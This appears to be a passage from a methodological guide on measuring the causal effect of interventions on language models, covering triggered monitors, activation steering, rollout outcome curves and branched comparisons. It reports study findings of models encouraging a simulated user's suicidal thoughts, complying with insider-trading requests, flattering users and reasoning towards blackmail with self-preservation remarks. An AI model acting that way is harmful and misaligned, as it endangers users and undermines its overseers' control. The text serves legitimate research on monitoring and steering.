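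This test doesn't show whether capping prevents drift over a long conversation. To examine that, the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap on in a few case studies. In one, the uncapped Llama model encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped model recognised them as signs of serious distress. The user's messages were fixed in these replays, but a real user would have responded differently to the capped model.

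Another case study shows how a cap could get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's position moved far from the assistant end of the axis. Later requests for ordinary explanations brought it back into the normal range with no cap. Qwen had consistently complied with a harmful request before, but now refused it in half of the rollouts (sampled continuations). If a researcher had switched on a cap at the low point and compared later turns with earlier ones, the cap would have appeared to cause this change.

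The user's latest message predicted the model's position far better than it predicted the change in position since the previous reply, where it explained about 10% of the variation. The researchers conclude that the position depends more on that message than on the previous position. A single odd request may therefore cause only a brief dip, whereas a distressed user who keeps writing in the same way may cause lasting drift. A trigger that responds to one low reading cannot distinguish a brief dip from lasting drift.

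### Randomising whether the intervention fires

A researcher can remove both biases by randomly deciding whether to intervene each time the trigger fires. For example, when a score passes 65, the software could skip the intervention at random half the time. The treated and untreated moments then have, on average, the same momentum and the same chance excess.

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, scores in both groups average 69.4 at the trigger. Suppose the intervention lowers the next score by 4 points. That score then averages 59.7 in the untreated group and 55.7 in the treated group. A before-and-after comparison of the treated group would show a fall of 13.7 points, while the difference between the groups gives the correct 4. About 155 triggered moments would give an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level.

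Researchers in mobile health call this design a micro-randomised trial. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 and then counted the person's steps over the next half hour. It sent nothing, and did not randomise, if sensors indicated that the person was driving or already walking.

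In another of their examples, the trigger depends directly on the behaviour under study. An app for young people who drink heavily or use cannabis asked them to complete a daily survey. If they did, it showed them a reward, such as a meme, with probability 0.5. The outcome was whether they completed the next day's survey. People who respond one day are probably more likely to respond the next, so comparing rewarded days with all other days would confuse this existing habit with an effect of the reward. Randomising only among those who had completed the survey avoids this error.

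The design estimates what Qian and colleagues call a causal excursion effect. For a monitor, it is

E[Y(past, 1) − Y(past, 0) | the trigger fired],

where Y is the outcome soon after the trigger, 1 and 0 again mean with and without the intervention, and "past" stands for all the interventions already made. The effect is an average over the moments when the trigger fired, so it does not show what the same intervention would do to a conversation with a score of 50.

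The effect also depends on how often earlier interventions occurred. Qian and colleagues compare a prompt sent every other day with one sent four times a day, which people may start to ignore. Frequency also matters for the agent critic, because its interventions triggered further ones. Randomising each intervention with probability 0.5 would interrupt agents less often, so it could understate the harm of a critic that always intervenes. To measure the effect of using the critic, a researcher should randomise whole tasks to run with or without it, or run each task both ways, as Vasudev and colleagues did.

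An activation cap can act on hundreds of tokens in one reply, and each altered token affects those that follow. Choosing at random for each token whether to apply the cap would produce partly capped replies, unlike those of either system being compared. It would be simpler to choose at random once, when the cap first triggers, and keep that choice for the rest of the conversation. The difference between the groups then estimates the effect of having the cap available from that point on.

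Randomisation also requires a trigger that works. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), 38 smokers wore sensors meant to detect smoking and negative mood. When the sensors found an eligible moment, the app sent a mindfulness message, a motivational message or nothing, at random. The sensors failed to detect smoking and strong negative mood as planned, so the researchers analysed only the calmer and smoke-free moments. Among participants who followed the programme closely, negative mood was lower after messages in the second week. The trial could not show whether the messages helped at the difficult moments they were designed for.

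Withholding the intervention is unacceptable after some triggers, such as a real user's message about suicide. The software should always deliver the intervention in these cases. HeartSteps had a similarly fixed rule and never sent walking suggestions to people who were driving. Because the intervention is never withheld after these triggers, the trial provides no evidence about its effect there, though researchers can still study such cases with simulated users.

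## Recording the trajectory before the intervention

A record made before the intervention shows whether a behaviour was already changing. It can include a score for the behaviour at each step, the natural activation of the feature the researcher plans to steer (its strength without steering), and the outcome the run would probably reach without the intervention.

### Scores for the behaviour

A grader can often rate each reply, as with the flattery scores that rose from 0.30 to 0.50. Some traits rarely show in ordinary replies, so the researcher has to ask about them. *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating long conversations with stable characters, asks a simulated client the same questions about concerns, emotions and motivation at predefined turns. It converts each answer into a vector and computes its cosine distance from the client's first answer to that question. The distance is 0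 when the two vectors point the same way.

*SPASM* also summarises each conversation by the area under the resulting curve. That suits comparisons between whole conversations, but rising distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give the same area as falling distances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a researcher planning an intervention needs the value at each turn.

Asking the model questions can change the trajectory, since a question about a character's motives may reinforce that character and slow the drift. It is safer to copy the conversation at each measurement point, ask the questions in the copy and then discard the copy.

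### The feature's natural activation

Adding a constant to a feature changes its activation by the same amount whatever its natural level, but fixing the feature at a set value changes it by the difference between that value and its natural activation. The change therefore shrinks as the natural activation approaches the set value. Suppose the flattery feature's natural activation climbs from 1 at turn one to 6 at turn six. Fixing it at 8 raises it by 7 at turn one but by only 2 at turn six. Without a record of the natural activation, a researcher might conclude that models become harder to steer as conversations get longer.

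The smaller dose follows from the formula for fixing an activation h along a steering vector v, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives as

h ← h + αv − uuᵀh,

where u is v rescaled to length 1. The last term removes whatever h already had along that direction, and αv puts in the chosen amount. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a variant that fixes a feature only when its natural activation is below the target. A feature already above the target then receives no dose at all.

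The difference matters most when the target value is modest. Templeton and colleagues typically had to hold features at values outside their observed range to get interesting results, and usually tried values up to 10 times a feature's maximum. At 10 times the maximum, a feature already at half its maximum is still raised by 95% as much as an inactive one.

Adding to an activation and fixing it at a target can also produce different trends after the switch. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, steered text-to-speech models that generate speech token by token from their own earlier output. When they added a constant push towards faster speech, one model kept accelerating throughout a long sentence. When they fixed the activation at a target along the same direction, the model reached its new speed within a few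 words and held it. A slope after the switch can therefore be an effect of the steering, and the researcher needs the earlier slope for comparison.

Verdini and colleagues could tell slow from fast speech using the activations at almost any layer, but steering changed the speed only when applied to the middle layers. A feature's activation at a given layer may therefore follow the behaviour closely even if the feature has little influence on the behaviour at that layer.

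A feature's activation can also fail to indicate that a behaviour is coming. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already occurred, predicted it poorly from earlier reasoning, while probes trained on the whole response did better. Researchers usually build steering vectors from finished answers too, so the natural activation along such a vector may stay flat while the behaviour becomes more likely.

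### Measuring the likely outcome with rollouts

Researchers can estimate the likely outcome by having the model finish the same text many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) for reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. They chose 10 mathematics questions that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

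They split each trace into sentences. For each sentence, they kept the text up to that point as a prefix and had the model finish the solution 100 times. The final answers of those rollouts give a distribution, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another. Together, the distributions give an outcome curve, which shows how the probability of a correct answer changes over the trace.

One question asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of correct rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. The researchers also tried interrupting the model and demanding an immediate answer, but this missed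 the jump because the model had chosen a better plan and not yet carried it out.

To measure how much a sentence Sᵢ matters, Bogdan and colleagues compare rollouts that start just after it with rollouts that start just before it. In the latter, the model writes a replacement sentence Tᵢ. They keep only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning, judged by the similarity of the sentences' vectors, and define counterfactual importance as

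D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)],

where A is the final answer with the original sentence, A′ is the final answer with a replacement, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift. If there are only two possible answers, and a sentence raises the share of correct ones from 50% to 90%, its importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A sentence that lowers the share from 50% to 10% has the same importance, so a researcher looking for a trend should read the outcome curve itself, which shows the direction.

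Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had higher counterfactual importance than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations ranked highest when importance was measured with forced answers, although an earlier plan may already have determined what the model would calculate. The pattern was similar in a second model with 8 billion parameters. The sample was small, and the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence.

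Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had earlier measured outcome curves token by token in GPT-3.5. They looked for jumps with a statistical model that splits a curve into segments and fits a line to each. They counted a jump when at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no break.

### A trend that the text does not show

Suppose a model is reviewing a user's weak business plan. It spends the first 20 sentences summarising the plan in neutral terms, and a grader gives every passage the same low flattery score. At four points the researcher also samples 100 rollouts and counts how many end by praising the plan:

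| Prefix ends at sentence | Flattery score | Rollouts that end in praise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 15 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 60% |

The researcher then switches on a flattery feature, and 70% of the steered rollouts end in praise. Without the feature, 60% of the rollouts from sentence 20 ended in praise, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Someone who had recorded only the flattery scores would see a flat line followed by frequent praise and credit the feature with nearly all of it.

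Sampling error also affects how much of the trend the researcher can see. The rise from 10% to 15% is about one standard error, so it could easily be noise. The rise from 15% to 40% is about four standard errors, and the rise from 40% to 60% is about three.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar hidden rise in real traces. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B. For each of 40 questions, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 rollouts from each sentence of the trace onwards. The share that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the trace, with no single sentence responsible. Some rise was inevitable because they had chosen traces that ended in that answer,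 but it could have come in one jump.

The text can also suggest a change that the outcome curve does not show. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied traces in which models decided to blackmail someone. Sentences about the model's own survival had a negligible effect on whether a rollout ended in blackmail, even when they counted only rollouts in which the idea never returned. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. A grader who scored the text for talk of self-preservation could record a large rise while the probability of blackmail stayed level.

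### Reducing the cost

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts at every sentence would take about 14,400 rollouts for an average trace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 rollouts at every sixteenth token of responses up to 600 tokens long, which takes at most about 620 rollouts per response. Using fewer rollouts makes each point less precise. For an answer with a probability near 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 rollouts and 5 with 100.

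Even at that resolution, they found that traces with the same final answer had reached it in different ways. In some, the correct answer was the most probable throughout, while in others it became the most probable partway through. They also found that a curve of the model's uncertainty alone can hide a switch between answers. A model that moves from 80% confidence in one answer to 80% confidence in another is equally uncertain at both points, so the record must show which outcome is becoming more probable.

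Kortukov and colleagues used 10 rollouts per sentence to follow behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. In one example, the model complied in 70% of rollouts when the response opened with "Okay" and in 40% when it opened with "Alright". They attribute the difference to the wording, but with 10 rollouts per opening its standard error is about 21 points, so chance could easily explain it.

Their probes can forecast behaviour with less compute once the researcher has collected enough rollouts to train them. Depending on the model and behaviour, the probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Their probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. In the business-plan example, a probe that accurate could detect the rise from 10% to 60% but not the initial rise to 15%.

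An outcome curve should start before the first word of the response, because one that starts later, at sentence five for example, may begin after the model has made its decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict with over 90% accuracy whether it would call an external tool.

### Rules for taking the record

Two measurements give a slope but cannot show whether the slope is changing. Flattery scores of 0.30 at turn one and 0.50 at turn five could come from a steady climb through 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, or from a climb through 0.44, 0.48 and 0.49 that has almost stopped. In the simulated-student experiment, a straight line through the first two measurements would have overstated the control arm's later rate of decline more than threefold.

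Three points can reveal a bend, though noise can produce one too. For m equally spaced scores with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of a fitted straight line's slope is

σ√(12/(m(m² − 1))).

With σ = 5, as in the earlier ten-turn example, the standard error of the slope is 3.5 points a turn for three scores, 1.6 for five and 0.6 for ten. A trend of 3 points a turn is therefore indistinguishable from noise with three scores, doubtful with five and clear with ten.

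The scored segments should be the same length. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing praise, a five-sentence segment has about a 41% chance of containing some, and a ten-sentence segment has a 65% chance. Replies that only grew longer would therefore seem to become more flattering. The intervention can also change the length. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, steering for or against a tool call lengthened the reasoning in most cases. Researchers should therefore align measurements by tokens or sentences, because steering may change where the halfway point of a response falls.

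Judges should not know which segments come from before the intervention. A judge who knows that a flattery feature is on may look harder for flattery, and a language model acting as judge may react to an added prompt if it can see one. The researcher can remove such clues and shuffle the segments before scoring. The same version of the judge should score every segment, since updating the judge partway through could itself create a trend in the scores.

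The researcher should also fix the start of the intervention before the run, for example at turn six. If the researcher chooses it after seeing the scores, the design becomes a triggered intervention, with the same biases. Outcome curves carry the same risk if the researcher picks the prefix with the highest share of praise.

### Trends that stop or turn

Recording a behaviour before the intervention can show that it was already changing, but not that the change would have continued. If a model's flattery has risen for five turns, it may have reached its ceiling, or the user may be about to change the subject.

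Extrapolating an outcome curve from its recent slope is usually a mistake. Each point already averages over all the ways the model might continue from that prefix. The next sentence may raise or lower the probability, but the expected next value equals the current one, which makes the sequence a martingale. After 10%, 15%, 40% and 60%, the best forecast for the untreated run is 60%, not the 80% that the recent slope suggests. This no longer holds if the researcher picked the trace because it ended in praise, since its curve then has to climb towards 100%.

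A flat trend before an intervention also doesn't guarantee that the outcome would have stayed flat without it. On one question that Bigelow and colleagues put to GPT-3.5, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most probable until the 34th token, when the probability suddenly shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. In the binary-digits trace, the share of correct rollouts fell for several sentences and then jumped. If a researcher had inserted a useless hint after sentence 12 and assumed that the decline would continue, the hint would have appeared to cause the jump.

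## Branching a response or conversation at the moment of intervention

Branching removes the need to guess how a trend would have continued. The researcher copies the system at the moment of intervention, then continues some copies with the intervention and others, the control arm, without it. The control arm's average outcome estimates Y(0), the outcome without the intervention, at the same later point where the treated copies show Y(1), the outcome with it.

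### The procedure

Suppose flattery has been rising in a conversation and a researcher plans to switch on a feature at turn six. The steps are:

1. Save the prefix as exact tokens, including the system prompt and any hidden instructions. Saving only the visible text is risky, because software may split the same text into different tokens the second time.
2. Save everything else that affects the next token: the model version, the sampling settings, the model's cached internal state and, for an agent, its files and tools.
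3. Make the copies, say 100 per arm, and give each one its own random numbers.
4. Switch the feature on in the treated copies only, and continue both arms for the same number of turns or tokens.
5. Shuffle the finished rollouts, have a judge score them without knowing the arm, and subtract the control average from the treated average.

The cached state holds the vectors that the model computed for earlier tokens and uses to generate new ones. If nobody steered the model before the branch point, the tokens and weights determine the cache, so the software can rebuild it apart from small rounding differences. If steering began earlier, rebuilding the cache from the text alone would remove the part of the treatment stored in it.

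The continuation that the researcher saw first should not count as a control rollout, because it may be the reason the researcher picked this conversation. Fresh rollouts from the same prefix avoid this selection effect.

The analysis should include every fresh rollout, even the broken ones. Strong steering can make a model repeat itself, and discarding those replies would mean comparing a selected subset of the steered replies with all of the control replies. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept, so a garbled reply counts as a failure.

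### Why the trend drops out

Suppose 10% of rollouts from the start of a response end in flattery. From the branch point, 60% of untreated rollouts end in flattery, and 68% do with the feature on. A before-and-after comparison estimates the effect as 68 − 10 = 58 percentage points, while branching estimates it as 68 − 60 = 8. The other 50 points come from how the text had developed before the intervention.

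The branched comparison estimates

E[Y | prefix, feature on] − E[Y | prefix, feature off].

Anything that was pushing the behaviour upwards, such as earlier compliments or a warm user, is in the prefix both arms share. Subtracting one arm's score from the other's removes its effect, whether the trend was straight, curved or close to a ceiling. This also works when a high score triggered the intervention, because both arms start with the same chance excess in the score and lose it at the same rate.

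Chance still separates the arms after the branch point, so a single pair of rollouts says very little. At rates of 60% and 68%, only the treated rollout would end in flattery 27% of the time, and only the control rollout 19% of the time. In the remaining 54% of pairs the two would agree. With n rollouts per arm, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/n + 0.68 × 0.32/n).

With 100 rollouts per arm, the standard error is 6.8 points, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −5 to 21 points. With 1,000 rollouts per arm, the interval runs from about 4 to 12. A researcher needs about 560 rollouts per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect at the 5% significance level.

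Using the same random numbers in both arms does little to reduce the number of rollouts needed, because the two texts usually diverge soon after the first token that differs. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but each prefix then yields only one continuation per arm, so the researcher needs many prefixes instead of many rollouts.

### One prefix or many

The 8 points are the effect from one particular prefix. If steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as in the model by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, the same steering that raises a probability from 60% to 68% would raise a probability of 95% only to 96.4%. Effects can also differ in sign between conversations. A feature that adds 30 points in half of all conversations and removes 14 in the other half has an average effect of 8.

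Averaging over prefixes estimates how much the feature would change conversations of a certain kind, which is what a company needs to know before deploying it. The average does not explain why a particular conversation went the way it did. It also depends on how the researcher collected the prefixes, since ordinary conversations and conversations that set off a monitor may respond differently to the feature.

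The best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prefixes depends on which of the two questions the researcher wants to answer. Suppose the true effect varies between prefixes with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researcher can run a total of 1,000 rollouts per arm. If rollouts from each prefix vary about as much as in the example, the standard error of the average effect over J prefixes is √(20²/J + 4,576/1,000) points, where 4,576 is the sum of the two arms' variances per rollout, 60 × 40 + 68 × 32.

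| Prefixes | Rollouts per arm from each | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.2 points |

A thousand rollouts from one prefix measure its own effect to within about 2 points and reveal almost nothing about the average.

Macar and colleagues used both allocations. They sampled 100 rollouts from each sentence of 20 blackmail traces per model. To study how Qwen3-8B screens résumés, they generated 500 reasoning traces for each version of a résumé but sampled only one rollout from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the chance of an interview after each group. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for instance, made the model more likely to answer "no". One rollout per sentence is not useful for studying a single trace, but the average over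 hundreds of traces is informative.

### Checking what the treated arm received

Branching makes the arms alike up to the intervention. But besides introducing the concept under test, the intervention may run extra code, disturb the activations or lengthen the text. Sham interventions control for these effects by matching the real one in size, length or timing while leaving out the concept.

The simplest check is to run the steering code at zero strength. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied requests with a mildly unkind premise, to which Llama 3.3 70B often replied with a clarifying question instead of an answer. The version served by a hosting company did so for 42 of 100 requests. Steering required running the published weights separately, which could have changed the behaviour by itself. At zero strength, the separate copy asked for clarification on 40% of 50 test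 requests, and 48 of its 50 replies received the same label as the hosted version's, so the change of software had very little effect on the behaviour.

The zero-strength run is also the right baseline. Across seven strengths from −12 to +12, the rate of clarifying questions was 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86%. The rate at zero strength was 40%, so the strongest upward push added 46 points and the strongest downward push removed 40. The paper's abstract describes the direction as driving the behaviour from 0% to 86%, but both figures come from steered runs.

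A sham intervention of the same size tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. When Jalal-Kamali removed the direction from the activations at all 80 layers, clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 requests and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 clarifying questions in the first set and 23 in the second. It also changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, so the sham did affect the model's output.

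The timing of an intervention can matter as much as its size. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) presents a method that shortens mathematical reasoning by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, where models tend to start rechecking their work. On 1,319 school-level questions, the method cut token count by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. At full strength, the added vector is as long as the activation it modifies, and a vector that large might shorten an answer merely by disrupting it. The control runs therefore add random vectors of the same length on the same schedule.

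Random directions can be too easy a comparison, however. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models worked examples of a simple task followed by a new case. In half the prompts they shuffled the answers among the examples, which hid the task. They then changed the activation at the last token of each shuffled prompt and measured how far the model moved back towards the right answer. A score of 0 means no average improvement. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. Qwen converted verbs to the past tense and Llama translated English into Spanish, with 64 test prompts each:

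| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Random or other task-related directions, same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |

In Llama, only the vector for the task worked. In Qwen, three other task-related directions worked at least as well as the intended one, and only the random direction was clearly weaker, at 0.175. A researcher who had used only a random direction as the sham would have concluded that Qwen's vector was specific to its task.

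The last row concerns the size of the steering vectors. The activation at that layer differed between the shuffled and the correct prompt by a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, and the effect almost vanished when Shih and colleagues shrank them to the size of the natural difference. They had chosen each task and layer because steering worked well there, so weak vectors do not explain the drop.

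A branched experiment with a very strong vector thus shows what effect the vector can have, but not that the feature's own rise produced the trend. In the flattery case, where the natural activation climbed from 1 to 6, a researcher could test this by branching at turn one, holding the feature at 1 in one arm and leaving it alone in the other. If flattery climbs equally fast in both arms, the feature's growth was not necessary for the trend.

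### Inserting sentences

Researchers also intervene by inserting text. Macar and colleagues added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar ideas to reasoning traces that were heading towards blackmail. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from another model or trace had effects near zero. They then sampled many next sentences from the same prefix and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These reduced blackmail much more, and in some cases eliminated it.

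Given the same model and settings, a continuation depends only on the tokens before it, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as an identical sampled one. Any difference in their effects must come from the wording and how well it fits the preceding text. Handwritten sentences had no visible influence on the next stretch of reasoning in 24.5% of the blackmail insertions, compared with 11.4% for sampled sentences. An experiment that inserts only awkward sentences may therefore understate how much the idea they express matters.

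The researchers made their main insertions at the five positions in each trace where the original sentences most influenced the outcome. Insertions at random positions gave similar results, which suggests the effect isn't specific to influential positions. A fair control for any insertion is a neutral sentence of about the same length at the same place, preferably one the model would plausibly write there. Without this control, the effect of the inserted idea can't be separated from the effect of the interruption.

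### Separating the text from the steering

Once steering has run for a while, it affects the next token both directly and through the text already written under steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated concept, such as cooking terms during a question about organising closets. In 7.4% of steered responses, Llama 3.3 70B wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again, and the new attempt was better in about half of those. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart.

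In those figures, steering appears to cause self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues then had an unsteered copy of the model continue from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses, a technique called prefilling. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when the steering continued. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, versus about 50% under steering.

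Steering raises the rate of restarts when the comparison begins at the first word, because it produces mistakes for the model to correct. It lowers the rate when the comparison begins from text that has already gone off topic, because further steering makes the model less likely to correct those mistakes. Both results are valid, and the branch point determines which effect the researcher measures.

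The same researchers asked why the model stayed on topic after correcting itself, even though the steering was still on. For each of 447 episodes, they compared three kinds of steered continuation, scored for relevance out of 100. Continuations with no prefix averaged 8.7. Those that followed an on-topic passage by the unsteered model, matched in length to the corrected text, averaged 30.4. The text the steered model actually wrote after correcting itself averaged 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement.

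The unexplained half may be smaller than it looks, because the paper counts an episode as successful resistance only if the later attempt scored higher than the first. The 54.5 average therefore comes from continuations selected partly for scoring well, while the other two averages come from newly sampled ones. Sampling new steered continuations from the moment of correction would remove that advantage.

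### What remains after the feature is switched off

After a researcher stops steering a feature, the earlier steered replies still influence the conversation, and the model's cache can separately preserve some of the steering's effect. At each layer, the model stores a key vector and a value vector for every token. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to select which earlier tokens to draw on and takes information from their values. Steering at one layer changes the keys and values computed in the layers above it, and those altered vectors remain in the cache after the steering stops.

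*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that relies on this route alone. The model first processes the prompt normally. The software then changes the stored keys K and values V at one token,

K* = K + cₖSₖ and V* = V + cᵥSᵥ,

where each S is a steering vector and each c sets its strength. Nothing else changes during generation, so any effect on the reply has to come through the cache.

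Cached information can override the printed text. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained models to write the current state after each move in a series. They then edited the internal representation of one written state without changing the printed token. On test cases where the edited representation and the printed token would lead to different next states, the model followed the edited representation 80% of the time in one variant of the task and 91% in the other. For control edits of the same kind, the rate was about 2%. In the first variant, blocking a single attention link from the token whose representation was edited to the position that predicts the next state removed 94% of the effect.

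Other effects that outlast the steering could come from the text alone. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B only at the last token of the prompt. The model then wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal, without further steering. An unsteered model would probably also refuse if its response already began with "Sorry".

A researcher can measure the two routes separately. Suppose the feature was on from turn six to turn nine, and the question is what remains at turn ten. Three sets of rollouts, all with the feature off, might give these results:

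| Text of turns six to nine | Cache | Average flattery at turn ten |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | As the steering left it | 0.64 |
| Steered | Rebuilt from the text without steering | 0.60 |
| Untreated | Untreated | 0.50 |

The top two rows differ by 0.04, which is the effect carried over through the cache, and the bottom two differ by 0.10, which is the effect carried over through the text. Prefilling, as in the self-correction study, corresponds to the middle row. Software that discards the cache between turns and rebuilds it without steering will also produce the middle row's result, so two laboratories running what looks like the same experiment can get different results.

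Carry-over undermines designs that switch a feature on and off repeatedly within one conversation. If a feature promotes flattery and some of its effect persists into the "off" turns, the baseline level of flattery is too high and the feature's effect looks too small. Branching the conversation again at each switch avoids this problem.

The effect of steering can also change as it is repeated. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports tests on Qwen3-8B over 20 turns with a persistent cache. Under one common method of adding a vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in loops. With a system prompt naming the concept instead, the share fell from 91% to 71%. These figures don't separate the cache's contribution from the text's, but they show that an effect measured one turn after the branch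 point may poorly predict the effect at turn 20.

### When another model takes over

Replacing the model in the middle of a conversation is also an intervention, and its measured effect again depends on the choice of control. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write all but the last turn of a dialogue and another write the last. They tested every pairing of nine models on 200 dialogues from each of two benchmarks. In their baseline, the second model wrote the whole dialogue, so the two arms did not share a prefix.

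That baseline measures how well a model continues a conversation history it did not write. On an instruction-following benchmark, the effects ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. The largest gain came when GPT-5 nano finished a dialogue begun by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success required meeting the constraints from every turn, so part of that gain may come from Claude's earlier replies.

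A provider deciding whether to switch models in a conversation already under way needs a different comparison, in which the original model finishes its own dialogue. The published averages allow this comparison on the other benchmark, where models answer ten successive questions about a passage. The score measures the overlap between the last answer and a reference answer, from 0 to 1:

| Model that wrote turns one to nine | GPT-5 nano answers turn ten | DeepSeek v3.2 answers turn ten |
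|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.695 | 0.774 |

Khraishi and colleagues compare the two figures in the right-hand column and report that switching from GPT-5 nano to DeepSeek lowers the score by 0.045. For a user whose conversation began with GPT-5 nano, the relevant figures are in the top row, where the switch raises the score by 0.041. DeepSeek scores lower when continuing GPT-5 nano's conversation than when continuing its own, but still higher than GPT-5 nano does. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the gain is uncertain. Comparing the scores dialogue by dialogue would narrow the margin.

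### Copying an agent's surroundings

An agent changes its environment as it works, so branching its run requires copying the environment as well as the conversation. If the agent deleted a file before the intervention, the file must be missing in both arms. Each copy also needs its own file system, or the actions of treated agents will affect the untreated ones. Live websites cannot be copied, but software can record their responses and replay them. Replay fails if an agent requests an unrecorded page, which may happen more often in the treated arm if the intervention changes what the agent looks for.

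Small errors in copying the state at the branch point can change the outcome. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) built simulated physics puzzles in which agents run experiments before committing to an answer. In a catapult puzzle, changing the height of a dropped object by 0.25 units moved the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units, and in some regions the landing point varied chaotically. If the arms of an experiment began from slightly different heights, the researcher could mistake the resulting gap for an effect of the intervention.

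Simulated societies raise the same problem with hundreds of agents at once. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records every agent's action at every step. To create a branch, the platform rebuilds the starting population and surroundings, replays the recorded actions up to the fork and restores each agent's memory of its own recent actions. The agents then make new decisions from that point. In an example about the spread of opinions, two branches share the first four steps of an eight-step run, and one adds a media campaign at step five. The effect at step t is Y(E′ₜ) − Y(Eₜ), where E′ₜ and Eₜ are the surroundings with and without the campaign and Y is any quantity measured from them.

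Zhang and colleagues attribute every difference after the fork to the intervention, because both branches have the same population, decision rules and random seed. This reasoning holds when fixed rules determine the decisions. When a language model makes the decisions by random sampling, two branches may diverge even if neither receives the intervention, especially since several commercial providers do not let users set a seed, as Jalal-Kamali found. The researcher should therefore run each branch several times and use the spread among the control branches to estimate how large a difference chance alone can produce.

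### Live users

A real user cannot be copied, so after the branch point they respond to only one reply, and their next message is partly a result of the intervention. Replaying the user's recorded messages in the other arm keeps them constant, but some may not make sense there, like "thanks, that's kind" after a blunt reply. The 20-turn steering tests reduced this problem by using follow-up messages that referred to the previous reply without naming its subject, so they fitted almost any conversation.

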